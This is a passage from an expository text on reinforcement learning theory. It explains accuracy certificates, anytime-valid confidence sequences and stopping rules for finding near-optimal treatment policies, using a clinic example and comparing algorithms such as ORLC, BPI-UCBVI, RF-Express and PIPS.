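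The lower values also improve the upper ones. A drug's future value is easy to estimate if all the states it leads to are worth about the same, so a good width should depend on the standard deviation of the next state's value rather than its full range. Suppose a drug at the first visit always leads to states worth between 6.0 and 6.4 points. Then the standard deviation is at most 0.2, and the leading term of ORLC's width is about $1.7\phi$. A width based on the full range of 0 to 9 points would be $10\phi$, and the agent would need about 35 times as many observations to shrink it to the same size.

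But the relevant standard deviation is that of $V^\star$, which the agent doesn't know, so it has to use $\overline V$ and add a correction for the difference. In UCBVI-BF, an earlier optimistic algorithm by Azar, Osband and Munos, this correction comes from a complicated regret analysis and adds a $\sqrt{H^3T}$ term to the regret bound. ORLC can instead use $\overline V - \underline V$, which it has already computed and which is at least as large as $\overline V - V^\star$. Certification therefore makes exploration more efficient here, at least in theory. Dann and colleagues note that Zanette and Brunskill also found a benefit from lower bounds at about the same time, in work on regret that did not provide certificates.

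### How fast the certificates shrink

Dann and colleagues prove that ORLC satisfies the mistake version of the IPOC bound, with the number of certificates above $\epsilon$ at most of order

$$\left(\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\epsilon}\right)\ln\frac1\delta$$

up to constants and further logarithms. ORLC's other bounds in the table below follow from this one.

The table compares ORLC with four earlier algorithms: UCBVI-BF; Q-learning with optimistic bonuses; UCFH, which has a PAC bound for one tolerance chosen in advance; and UBEV, with which Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill introduced Uniform-PAC. The last row gives lower bounds for any algorithm. All entries omit constants and logarithms.

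| Algorithm | Regret over $T$ episodes | Episodes with a gap above $\epsilon$ | Certificates above $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | $\sqrt{SAH^2T} + \sqrt{H^3T} + S^2AH^2$ | none proved | none issued |
| Optimistic Q-learning | $\sqrt{SAH^4T} + S^{1.5}A^{1.5}H^{4.5}$ | none proved | none issued |
| UCFH | none proved | $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ | none issued |
| UBEV | $\sqrt{SAH^4T} + S^2AH^3$ | $SAH^4/\epsilon^2 + S^2AH^3/\epsilon$ | none issued |
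| ORLC | $\sqrt{SAH^2T} + S^2AH^3$ | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2 + S^2AH^3/\epsilon$ | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2 + S^2AH^3/\epsilon$ |
| Lower bound | $\sqrt{SAH^2T}$ | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ |

The comparison is slightly unfair to optimistic Q-learning and UBEV, which allow a drug's effects to change from visit to visit, while ORLC assumes they stay the same. Adapting the two algorithms to ORLC's assumption might improve their regret bounds by a factor of $\sqrt H$. The same assumption explains why ORLC's leading term has $H^2$ while Steier's sharpest rate has $H^3$.

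ORLC's leading term matches the lower bound, but for most practical tolerances the other term is much larger. Take a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a tolerance of one point. Then

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2} = 4{,}000, \qquad \frac{S^2AH^3}{\epsilon} = 400{,}000$$

The "lower-order" term is 100 times the leading one. The two become equal only at $\epsilon = 1/(SH) = 0.01$, a hundredth of a point on a scale of ten, where each is 40 million. A refinement in the appendix replaces one factor of $H$ with the smaller of $A$ and $H$, which cuts the lower-order term from 400,000 to 160,000 and moves the crossing point to 0.025. The regret bound is optimal only once $T$ reaches the order of $S^3AH^4$, which is also 40 million episodes here. So the theorem shows that ORLC is nearly optimal at very fine tolerances, but it is much less informative for a clinic that would accept a policy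 within one point of the best.

Dann and colleagues also compared ORLC in simulation with UCBVI-BF and a version of UBEV adapted to fixed dynamics. They used the version of ORLC that picks the smallest of several widths, and generated random problems with 20 states and 4 actions in which most state-action pairs had an average reward of zero. With 10 steps per episode, ORLC reached the optimal policy much faster than either alternative, and with 50 steps its lead grew. Both horizons are shorter than $SA = 80$, so UCBVI-BF also has an optimal leading term there, and Dann and colleagues attribute the difference to ORLC's tighter widths. The plots show the rewards earned in single runs, which they describe as representative, but not the size of the certificates. These results support the claim that computing lower bounds helps exploration, but they don't show how soon a user would see a certificate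 small enough to act on in a multi-step problem.

### Patients who differ

ORLC treats all patients as alike. Dann and colleagues propose a second algorithm, ORLC-SI (for "side information"), for patients with different ages and histories. It represents a patient's context as a list of numbers $x$ and assumes that every average reward and every transition probability is a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights are unknown and the same for all patients. ORLC-SI estimates them by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. It fits separate weights for the reward of each drug in each state and for the probability of each next state.

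For a new patient, the agent inserts $x$ into these formulas to get a model for that patient. It then runs the same backward recursion as ORLC. The confidence width now depends on how well earlier patients cover the new patient's features. For one state and drug, the agent keeps the matrix $N = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, which sums over its earlier observations, and the width is proportional to

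$$\lVert x\rVert_{N^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top N^{-1}x}$$

Suppose $x$ is $(1,0)$ for patients with healthy kidneys and $(0,1)$ for patients with kidney disease, and $\lambda = 1$. If the agent has given a drug to 1,000 patients with healthy kidneys and three with kidney disease, the formula gives $1/\sqrt{1001} \approx 0.03$ for healthy kidneys and $1/\sqrt 4 = 0.5$ for kidney disease. The width for patient 621, who has the rare kidney disease, is therefore about 16 times as large as for a patient with healthy kidneys.

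ORLC-SI's certificates add up to at most about $\sqrt{S^3AH^4T}$ over $T$ episodes, multiplied by $\lambda$, the number of features and logarithms. This bound improves on the best earlier regret bound for a similar model by a factor of $\sqrt{SAH}$. In the tabular case, where the only feature is the same for everyone, its leading term is still $SH$ times larger than ORLC's. With 10 states and 10 steps that is a factor of 100, so guaranteeing the same average certificate takes 10,000 times as many episodes. Part of the reason is that ORLC-SI allows for an error in the probability of every next state and multiplies that error by the sum of the next states' upper values. It does not use lower values to tighten the upper ones, and Dann and colleagues leave open whether it could.

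The certificates still tracked the true gaps well in simulation. Their correlation was 0.88 over eight million episodes of the single-step problem with 40 actions, even though more than half of the alarms at 0.2 were false. For this test and the one with a shift in contexts, Dann and colleagues used a refined version that also requires the next-state probabilities to sum to one. Outside such simulations, misspecified features can make a certificate false.

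ORLC-SI has only a cumulative bound, because it keeps returning to old mistakes, as in the example with patients of kinds A and B. The growing margin in that example comes from the full width, which multiplies $\lVert x\rVert_{N^{-1}}$ by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the determinant of $N$. For an A patient and drug 2, the margin is, up to constants,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_A + \ln n_B}{n_A}}$$

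where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the patients of each kind who have received that drug. Suppose 50 A patients have tried it. When 1,000 B patients have taken it too, the margin is 0.47. After a million B patients, it is 0.60. In ORLC this cannot happen, because $\phi(n)$ ignores all other states and actions.

*Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* stops the margin from growing by dividing the data into levels. Each new observation goes to the lowest level $l$ whose existing data leave an uncertainty $\lVert x\rVert$ above $2^{-l}$. With a single feature that always equals 1 and $\lambda = 1$, level 1 is full after 3 observations, level 2 after 15 and level 3 after 63. With more features, each level holds more observations, but still a finite number. The multiplier for the margin can therefore depend only on the level, not on the number of patients so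 far. The agent computes an upper bound from each level separately and uses the smallest.

In the example, the levels that show drug 2 to be worse for A patients eventually fill up. After that, B patients can no longer widen the margin on those levels, and the agent stops returning to the mistake. For single-step problems with $d$ features, the resulting algorithm has a gap above $\epsilon$ in at most about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. For longer episodes, a second algorithm called FLUTE has a bound of about $d^3H^5/\epsilon^2$ if rewards and transitions are linear in known features of the state and action. In the worst case, the number of levels can grow as fast as the number of episodes, which makes the computation slow, but the number of levels grows only logarithmically if all feature vectors have length 1. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023)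 extends the levels to nonlinear models with bounded eluder dimension, which is roughly how many observations in a row can each be poorly predicted by a model that fits all the earlier ones.

These algorithms compute only upper bounds, so they don't produce certificates. Adding certificates looks easy for single-step problems, because the confidence interval on each level also has a lower end, and the proof bounds each gap by a multiple of a width that the agent knows before it acts. For longer episodes, FLUTE's proof adds up the widths along the path the episode took. The agent can't know that path in advance, so a certificate would need a lower bound on the value of every state, as in ORLC.

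### Games against an opponent

Upper and lower values are also useful when two agents play against each other, but "suboptimal" then needs a new definition. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors get 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and both always play rock. Each averages 0.5, the same as two perfect players would, but either policy would lose every game to an opponent who always plays paper.

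Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure each policy against the opponent who exploits it best. Let $\mu$ be the policy of the player who maximises the return and $\nu$ that of the player who minimises it. Write $V^{\mu,\dagger}$ for the return of $\mu$ against its worst opponent, $V^{\dagger,\nu}$ for the return of the best opponent against $\nu$, and $V^\star$ for the return at *equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The gap of the pair is

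$$\left(V^{\dagger,\nu} - V^\star\right) + \left(V^\star - V^{\mu,\dagger}\right) = V^{\dagger,\nu} - V^{\mu,\dagger}$$

For the two players who always choose rock, it is $1 - 0 = 1$.

Bai and Jin's algorithm learns by playing against itself. It keeps an upper value for the maximising player and a lower value for the minimising player, and the two policies must be best responses to each other under these values. Its regret bound covers the gaps of the policies it runs. But finding the two policies requires solving a small game in every state, with different payoffs for each player, and researchers know of no efficient method for this in general.

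*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) replaces this step with one that a computer can solve quickly. Its algorithm, optimistic Nash Q-learning, chooses a joint distribution over both players' actions. The upper and lower values still enclose the equilibrium value with high probability, and the average distance between them shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, which is enough to learn the value of the game. But a small distance does not show that the policies from the run are hard to exploit, so unlike in ORLC, it does not certify the policy that the agent is running.

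Bai and colleagues solve this by building a new policy, the *certified policy*, out of the old ones. Each upper value in Nash Q-learning is a weighted average over earlier episodes, with more weight on recent ones, so it corresponds to a mixture of the policies from those episodes. The certified policy imitates this mixture. A player following it first picks one of the $K$ episodes at random and makes the first move as the agent would have made it then. After both sides have moved, they find the earlier episodes in which the same state and pair of moves occurred at that step, pick one according to the weights, and continue with the policy from that episode. They repeat this until the game ends.

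With $A$ actions for one player and $B$ for the other, the certified policies for both sides have a combined gap of at most $\epsilon$ after about $H^5SAB/\epsilon^2$ episodes. A second algorithm, Nash V-learning, needs about $H^6S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$, which is less if both players have more than $H$ actions. The player has to store the policies from all $K$ episodes, which takes memory. The guarantee comes at the end of learning and applies to a mixture that the agent may never have run. Like arm A, the mixture is a policy to recommend, and its guarantee does not bound the risk in any one episode of the run.

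### Certificates that hold only in total

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use the distance between an upper and a lower estimate to decide what to learn next. Their agent must find a good policy for each of $M$ reward functions in the same environment. A clinic, for example, might score the same treatments by symptoms, side effects and cost. Learning each policy separately would take $M$ times as many patients as learning one. Because the treatments work the same way whichever score is used, their algorithm needs only about $SAH^3\log M/\epsilon^2$ episodes (here, patients) in total.

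It works in phases. In each episode of the learning stage, it draws one reward function at random, according to a set of weights, and runs the optimistic policy for it. It also records the optimistic policies for all the other reward functions, without running them. At the end of the phase, it has an upper estimate $\hat v^+$ and a lower estimate $\hat v^-$ for each reward function, and it multiplies that function's weight by

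$$\exp\left(\frac{\hat v^+ - \hat v^-}{H}\right)$$

before rescaling all the weights to add up to one. With $H = 10$, a distance of 5 points multiplies the weight by 1.65 and a distance of 1 point by 1.11, so the agent spends more of the next phase on the goal it is less sure about.

The agent computes the lower estimate from new data, which solves the problem of the data-dependent policy. After the learning stage, it runs each of the phase's policies eight more times and builds a separate model from these *replay* episodes alone. The policies it evaluates were all in place before the replay began, so they do not depend on the replay data. This is simpler than ORLC's argument, but eight out of every nine episodes repeat old policies. The algorithm discards the replay data after each phase.

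Nor does the agent subtract a confidence width. It multiplies the future value after each action by $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of replay observations, and counts the future as worth nothing if it has tried the action too rarely. The result is low on average, but it can exceed the true value in any single phase. The distance $\hat v^+ - \hat v^-$, which Chen and Zhang call a "certificate gap", can even be negative. What they prove is a limit on the total overestimate. With high probability, and for all reward functions at once,

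$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\hat v^-_\ell - v_\ell\right) \le H\ln\frac{64M}{\delta}$$

where $v_\ell$ is the true average value of the policies in phase $\ell$. For $H = 10$, $M = 16$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the right-hand side is about 99 points. Over 1,000 phases that is an average of 0.1 points, but nothing in the inequality prevents an error of several points in one phase.

These numbers are therefore not certificates in the IPOC sense, and a doctor could not use one to decide about patient 620. Chen and Zhang deliberately gave up validity in each phase because ordinary lower bounds could require far more replay episodes than their budget allows. The final policy for each reward function is a random mixture of the policies recorded for it, so only the average over the whole run has to be right. In return, their bound has no additional term like ORLC's $S^2AH^3/\epsilon$. Their result does not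 show whether an agent could avoid that term and still issue a valid certificate before every episode.

In tests on random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps, the algorithm learned one policy for each of 16 reward functions. The worst of the 16 policies was on average within 0.1 of optimal after 2,048 episodes, earlier than with any of four other methods. When the number of reward functions rose from 4 to 128, the episodes needed for this accuracy rose only from about 1,240 to 3,153. The other methods explore without knowing the reward functions, which is harder, so some of the algorithm's advantage comes from the extra information.

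## Stopping exploration when the certificate is small enough

An agent that issues a valid certificate before every episode can use it to decide when to stop exploring. The user chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the agent stops at the first episode whose certificate is no larger:

$$\tau = \min\{k : \epsilon_k \le \epsilon\}$$

It returns the policy $\pi_\tau$, and the clinic uses that policy for every later patient. If the tolerance is one point and the certificate for patient 3,000 is 0.9, exploration ends by patient 3,000. Nobody has to fix the number of patients beforehand, so an easy problem can take fewer patients than a hard one. The rule suits problems without contexts, because a certificate for one kind of patient doesn't apply to another.

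The rule is sound because an IPOC bound covers all the certificates in a run at once, including the one that ends exploration. A separate 95 percent guarantee for each certificate would not be enough, because the rule selects small certificates, and some may be small only because the data were unlucky.

### Checking an ordinary interval again and again

Medical statisticians know this problem from clinical trials. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and a researcher compares them after every pair of patients. Each time, the researcher computes an ordinary 95 percent interval for the difference and announces a winner as soon as the interval excludes zero. With a single look at the data, this produces a false winner 5 percent of the time. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulates the error for repeated looks, assuming normally distributed outcomes with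 a known variance:

| Looks at the data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false winner | 5% | 14% | 19% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

After 1,000 looks at the data, a false winner is more likely than not, and a researcher willing to keep looking forever is certain to find one.

In a survey of 40 cancer trials that Pocock reports, researchers had analysed the results of 33 while the trial was still running. Of the 38 trials whose researchers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. To allow for repeated looks at the data, Pocock makes the test at each look stricter. With ten looks, a significance level of about 1 percent per test keeps the overall error rate at 5 percent. But the number of looks has to be chosen in advance, which isn't possible for an agent that checks after every episode until it succeeds.

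The errors also cluster. According to *On the Proportion of Time that a Conventional Confidence Interval Covers* (2026), in most runs a high-confidence interval contains the true value for a larger share of the time than its nominal level. This is offset by a few unlucky runs in which the interval misses for long stretches. A single check at a time fixed in advance will rarely fall in such a stretch, but a stopping rule checks at every moment and acts on the first miss.

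### Intervals that hold at every moment

A *confidence sequence* removes the problem. It is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ for an unknown quantity $\theta$ such that

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta \in C_t \text{ for every } t \ge 1) \ge 1-\delta$$

Ordinary intervals satisfy only the weaker statement that, for every $t$, $\mathbb{P}(\theta \in C_t) \ge 1-\delta$. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, the key difference is that the stronger statement puts "for every $t$" inside the probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that the stronger statement is equivalent to correct coverage at every stopping time. Whatever rule ends the data collection, the interval at that moment contains $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee holds even if the researcher decides to stop and then changes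 their mind.

The construction resembles a bet. Suppose each observation has mean $\mu$ and is normally distributed with variance 1, and let $S_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ deviations from $\mu$. For any fixed $\lambda > 0$, the quantity

$$M_t = \exp\left(\lambda S_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 t\right)$$

behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and plays only fair games, without borrowing. Such a gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of *ever* holding 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. So with probability at least 95 percent, $M_t$ stays below 20 forever, which means that

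$$\frac{S_t}{t} < \frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda t} \quad\text{for every } t$$

This margin is valid simultaneously at all times, but it never falls below $\lambda/2$. Averaging the wealth of many gamblers with different values of $\lambda$ gives a margin that shrinks to zero. The new margin remains valid because the average is also the wealth of a gambler in a fair game.

For outcomes between 0 and 1, one of the formulas that Howard and colleagues give, rescaled to this range, has the margin

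$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{t}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the confidence sequence has a margin of 6.5 percentage points after 1,000 patients. The fixed-sample formula, which gave 738 patients for estimating a cure rate to within five points, has a margin of 4.3 points after the same number of patients. The confidence sequence needs about 1,720 patients for a five-point margin, but the researcher may check the interval after each one. A numerical version by Howard and colleagues is at most twice as wide as the usual normal-approximation interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

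Confidence sequences are already enough to choose a policy from a short list. Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, builds one for the return of each of $m$ candidate policies, using data collected under someone else's policy. A candidate drops out when its upper bound falls below another candidate's lower bound, and the analyst stops when one is left. That policy is the best on the list with probability at least $1-\delta$, though a better one may exist off the list. The wait grows with $\log m$ and with the inverse square of the difference between the best two candidates' returns. A long list therefore adds little to the wait, but it can be very long if the best two candidates are nearly equal. In Molitor's simulations, the method needed substantially fewer samples than designs that fix the sample size in advance.

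### BPI-UCBVI

The clinic can't list its $3^{50}$ policies and give each one its own confidence sequence. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, instead apply the stopping rule to the backward recursion. Their algorithm, BPI-UCBVI, does *best-policy identification*, which means it ignores the reward lost while exploring and must return a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes that the reward for each state and action is known. It also allows a drug's effect to differ between visits, so it keeps a separate count $n_h(s,a)$ for each visit $h$.

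The algorithm uses two logarithmic factors, and only the second depends strongly on the number of states:

$$\ell(n) = \ln\frac{3SAH}{\delta} + \ln(8e(n+1)), \qquad L(n) = \ln\frac{3SAH}{\delta} + S\ln(8e(n+1))$$

Before each episode, BPI-UCBVI computes upper values $\overline V_h$ and lower values $\underline V_h$, as ORLC does. The upper value of an action is

$$\overline Q_h = r_h + \hat P_h\overline V_{h+1} + 3\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_h}(\overline V_{h+1})\frac{\ell(n_h)}{n_h}} + 14H^2\frac{L(n_h)}{n_h} + \frac1H\hat P_h\left(\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1}\right)$$

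with a cap at $H$. Here $\hat P_h\overline V_{h+1}$ is the average upper value of the next state under the estimated probabilities, and $\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_h}$ is the corresponding variance. The sampling rule is optimistic: in each state, the next policy takes the action with the highest $\overline Q_h$.

The certificate comes from a second recursion. It starts from $G_{H+1} = 0$ and works backwards along the actions of the policy that the agent is about to run:

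$$G_h = \min\left\{H,\; 6\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_h}(\overline V_{h+1})\frac{\ell(n_h)}{n_h}} + 36H^2\frac{L(n_h)}{n_h} + \left(1+\frac3H\right)\hat P_h G_{h+1}\right\}$$

So $G_h$ adds the uncertainty at this visit to the average uncertainty at later visits, which is increased by a fraction $3/H$ at each visit to allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. Ménard and colleagues prove (Lemma 2) that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gaps of all policies in the run are simultaneously bounded by the corresponding values of $G_1$ in the starting state. The agent can compute this value from its own data after each episode. BPI-UCBVI stops when the value is at most $\epsilon$ and returns the policy it would have run next.

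The tolerance appears nowhere in the recursion, so a doctor can relax it during the run without losing the guarantee.

BPI-UCBVI tests only the certificate of its exploratory policy, which can make it stop later than necessary. In the earlier example with two slot machines, the optimistic choice B had a certificate of 0.60 and the safer choice A had 0.35. With a tolerance of 0.4, an agent that tests only B's certificate keeps pulling, although it could already return A.

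### Compared with picking a past policy at random

For small enough $\epsilon$, Theorem 2 by Ménard and colleagues limits the number of episodes before the stop, with probability $1-\delta$, to the order of

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

up to constants and further logarithms. This matches the best rate known for problems where the dynamics can change from visit to visit.

Without certificates, the clinic could run a low-regret algorithm and pick one of its past policies at random. If the average gap over $T$ episodes is about $\sqrt{c/T}$, where $c$ stands for the size of the problem, Markov's inequality guarantees a gap of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ once

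$$T \ge \frac{c}{\epsilon^2\delta^2}$$

The certificate replaces $1/\delta^2$ with $\ln(1/\delta)$. At $\delta = 0.01$, these factors are 10,000 and about 4.6. For the clinic with a tolerance of one point, they give 150 million patients without the certificate and 69,000 with it, ignoring constants.

The random pick is so inefficient because it doesn't use what the agent has learned about which policies are good. A clinic can avoid this inefficiency without certificates by drawing a new policy from the list for every later patient, because the expected gap of this mixture is exactly the average gap. Chen and Zhang's final policies are mixtures of this kind. However, some later patients would still get one of the poor policies from early in the run.

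Ménard and colleagues also consider a single policy that imitates the average behaviour of all $T$ policies. At each visit and in each state, it would choose each drug with the average probability under the past policies, weighting each policy by how often it reaches that state. Its gap would be no larger than the average gap, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ would be enough. But the weights depend on the true transition probabilities, so the agent can't compute this policy.

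### How late the rule stops

The constants in Theorem 2 are enormous. The full bound multiplies the rate by

$$5904\,e^{26}\left(\ln\frac{e^{30}\left(\ln(3SAH/\delta)+S\right)SAH^3}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

and the theorem requires $\epsilon \le 1/S^2$. In the clinic that is 0.04 points, far stricter than the one point a doctor might accept. At $\epsilon = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the bound is about $2 \times 10^{26}$ patients. Such a number mostly reflects how generously the proof rounds up, because the agent stops as soon as $G_1$ is small, whatever the theorem allows.

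But the recursion for $G$ has large constants too, and these do delay the stop. The term $36H^2L(n)/n$ is $3{,}600\,L(n)/n$ in the clinic, and it enters at each of the ten visits. After $t$ patients no count can exceed $t$. Adding up the ten terms with their surcharges gives

$$G_1 \ge 3{,}600 \times 42.6 \times \frac{L(t)}{t}$$

which stays above one point until about 16.5 million patients. This is a minimum: it assumes that every patient passes through the same states and gets the same drugs, and it leaves out the square-root term altogether. With the published constants, BPI-UCBVI therefore can't stop earlier in the clinic, even if it found the best policy after 500 patients. A user could shrink the constants to stop sooner, but Lemma 2 would no longer cover the result. The better remedy is a tighter valid width, like the refined version of ORLC.

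Experiments do not always test the stopping rule. In *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, Kone and Jamieson (2026) compared BPI-UCBVI with their own method and two others, but they ran all four without a stopping rule to keep the comparison fair. Their results show how soon each algorithm finds the best policy, but not how soon BPI-UCBVI could have proved that the policy was best.

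### Stopping before anyone has chosen the reward

Suppose the clinic wants to collect its data now and decide later how to weigh symptoms against side effects and cost. This is *reward-free exploration*, in which the agent observes only states and actions, and must afterwards be able to compute a good policy for any reward function it is given. Chen and Zhang's algorithm also handles several goals, but requires them to be specified in advance.

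Ménard and colleagues solve this problem with a second algorithm, RF-Express. It can't use upper values, because there are no rewards to add up. It keeps track of how badly its model might misjudge a policy, with $W_{H+1} = 0$ and

$$W_h(s,a) = \min\left\{H,\; 15H^2\frac{L(n_h)}{n_h} + \left(1+\frac1H\right)\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}W_{h+1}(s',a')\right\}$$

In each state, the agent takes the action with the largest $W_h$, so it goes where it knows least. Let $W$ be the largest value of $W_1$ in the starting state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's estimate of the return is off by at most $3e\sqrt W + W$ for every policy and every reward function at once. RF-Express stops when this bound is at most $\epsilon/2$.

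The stopping rule uses half the tolerance because two errors can add up. Once somebody has chosen a reward, the clinic computes the policy that is best in the model. The model may underrate the truly best policy by up to $\epsilon/2$ and overrate the computed one by up to $\epsilon/2$, so the computed policy can fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$.

The term in $W$ shrinks like $1/n$, while most exploration bonuses shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. It shrinks faster because $L(n)/n$ bounds the KL divergence between the estimated and true transition probabilities, a measure of how different two distributions are, which behaves like a squared error. The square root is taken later, in $3e\sqrt W$. The faster decay also means the agent moves on to other actions sooner. Ménard and colleagues credit this analysis with saving a factor of $H$ over the previous bound.

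At the stop, RF-Express has certified its *model*, which is a much stronger result than a certificate for one policy. In theory the extra cost looks modest. The required number of episodes is of the order of

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac1\delta + S\right)$$

so the number of states now appears next to the logarithm. This hardly matters with five states, but it does with 10,000. The constants hurt more. For the clinic, a tolerance of one point requires $W$ to fall below 0.0037. By the same kind of minimum as before, that takes about 820 million patients, 50 times as many as for BPI-UCBVI.

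### Good enough, or impossible

A hospital that already has a standard treatment may only want to know whether a new policy beats it. In *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Li and Cheung (2026) give the agent a threshold $\mu_0$. The agent must either output a policy whose return is at least $\mu_0$ or report that none exists.

The agent can't choose $\epsilon$ to make the ordinary rule do this. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the best is certain to reach $\mu_0$ only if $\epsilon$ is at most $\rho^\star - \mu_0$, and the agent doesn't know $\rho^\star$.

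Li and Cheung's algorithm, BEE-GPI, works in phases. It explores optimistically and computes a lower bound $l$ on the return of its current policy and an upper bound $u$ on the best achievable return. It stops exploring in one of two cases:

$$l - (C-1)(u-l) > \mu_0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad u < \mu_0$$

where $C$ is a constant above 1. If the second condition holds, no policy reaches the threshold. The first condition is slightly stricter than $l > \mu_0$. Rearranged, it becomes

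$$l - \mu_0 > \frac{C-1}{C}\,(u-\mu_0)$$

so the candidate must clear the threshold by a fixed share of the most that any policy could clear it by. This matters for the next step, because a policy that only just clears the threshold would take very long to verify.

When the doctor requires 6 points and $C = 1.1$, the interval $[6.5, 9.4]$ passes the first test because $6.5 - 0.29 = 6.21$ exceeds 6. The same interval is too wide for the ordinary rule with a tolerance of one point. The interval $[3.9, 4.6]$ passes the second test.

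The agent explores at a low level of confidence. The failure probability in phase $k$ is $3^{-k}$, so the first candidate policy may be wrong up to a third of the time. BEE-GPI then runs the candidate, unchanged, on new patients and computes a lower bound from their average return. The bound is valid however often the agent checks it. BEE-GPI returns the policy only if this bound reaches $\mu_0$. If the check runs out of patients first, the next phase begins. Suppose the candidate's average return in the clinic stays one point above the threshold. According to the first phase's formula, the check requires about 1,000 new patients with $\delta = 0.05$, and about 1,500 if $\delta$ is lowered a hundredfold to 0.0005.

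These numbers don't depend on how many states and actions there are, since the check concerns one fixed policy. If a good policy exists, the part of the expected number of episodes that grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$ is therefore only of the order of

$$\frac{H^2}{(\rho^\star-\mu_0)^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

although finding the candidate still takes an amount of exploration that depends on $S$ and $A$. If no good policy exists, the agent has to rule out every policy with high confidence, and $SA$ multiplies the logarithm too. For the same reason, BEE-GPI accepts the answer "none" only once the exploration itself has a failure probability below $\delta/10$. If the best return equals $\mu_0$ exactly, any algorithm with this guarantee needs infinitely many episodes on average, as Degenne and Koolen proved in 2019.

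A positive answer certifies that the policy meets the threshold. It leaves open how much better another policy might be.

Li and Cheung ran their algorithm, BEE-GPI, until it stopped by itself on two small problems with four states, two actions and eight steps, at $\delta = 0.001$. They compared it with BPI-UCRL, an earlier method for finding near-optimal policies, which they gave the exact value of $\rho^\star - \mu_0$, something no real user would know. BEE-GPI still stopped after fewer episodes at all five thresholds. A good policy existed in every test, so these experiments don't show how long a user would wait to learn that none exists.

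### Stopping when no challenger turns up

All the rules so far either accept a small shortfall or choose from a list, but some users may want the single best of all policies. A rule for $\epsilon$-optimal policies can find it only if the user knows the smallest gap between the best policy and any other and sets $\epsilon$ below that gap. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) introduced the first stopping rule for this goal. The rule checks whether the estimated rewards and transition probabilities are precise enough, measured by KL divergence, to conclude that the best policy in the estimated model is also the best in the true one. The probability of stopping with the wrong policy is at most $\delta$.

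Kone and Jamieson replace this check with a search for a counterexample. Their algorithm, PIPS, maintains a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the models that could have produced the data. Each episode starts with the policy that is best in the estimated model. PIPS then draws random models from a widened version of the posterior until it finds one, the *challenger*, in which a different policy is best. The agent next explores where the challenger and the estimated model differ most, because data from there will show which is wrong.

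As the data accumulate, challengers become rare. PIPS stops when $B(t,\delta)$ draws in a row fail to produce one. This number has to be large because a few failures are weak evidence. If 1 percent of the widened posterior still favours another policy, 300 draws will all miss it about 5 percent of the time.

The policy that PIPS returns when it stops is meant to be *exactly* optimal, assuming that only one policy is optimal. But Kone and Jamieson prove only that the probability of a wrong answer, divided by $\delta$, is at most 1 in the limit as $\delta$ approaches zero. The theorem gives no guarantee for a user who sets $\delta = 0.05$. PIPS also gives no number for the shortfall if the answer is wrong. In return, its expected number of episodes grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$ at the lowest rate that any correct algorithm can achieve on the given problem. BPI-UCBVI's theorem compares that algorithm's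 number of episodes only with what the hardest problems of the same size require.

Looking for the exact optimum can also require more patients than necessary. If two of the clinic's policies differ by a thousandth of a point, a rule with a tolerance of one point can accept either, while PIPS has to continue until it can tell them apart. With a small change, PIPS can also search for $\epsilon$-optimal policies, but Kone and Jamieson describe the guarantees for that version as suboptimal. In their experiments, which ran without the stopping rule, PIPS found the best policy sooner than its competitors, most clearly in a problem where the agent has to take poor actions first to reach the informative states.

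### Stopping when risk counts

A certificate for the expected return ignores how widely the outcomes vary around it. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, build the stopping rule for an objective that takes this variation into account. The *entropic value* of a policy with total reward $R$ is

$$V = \frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

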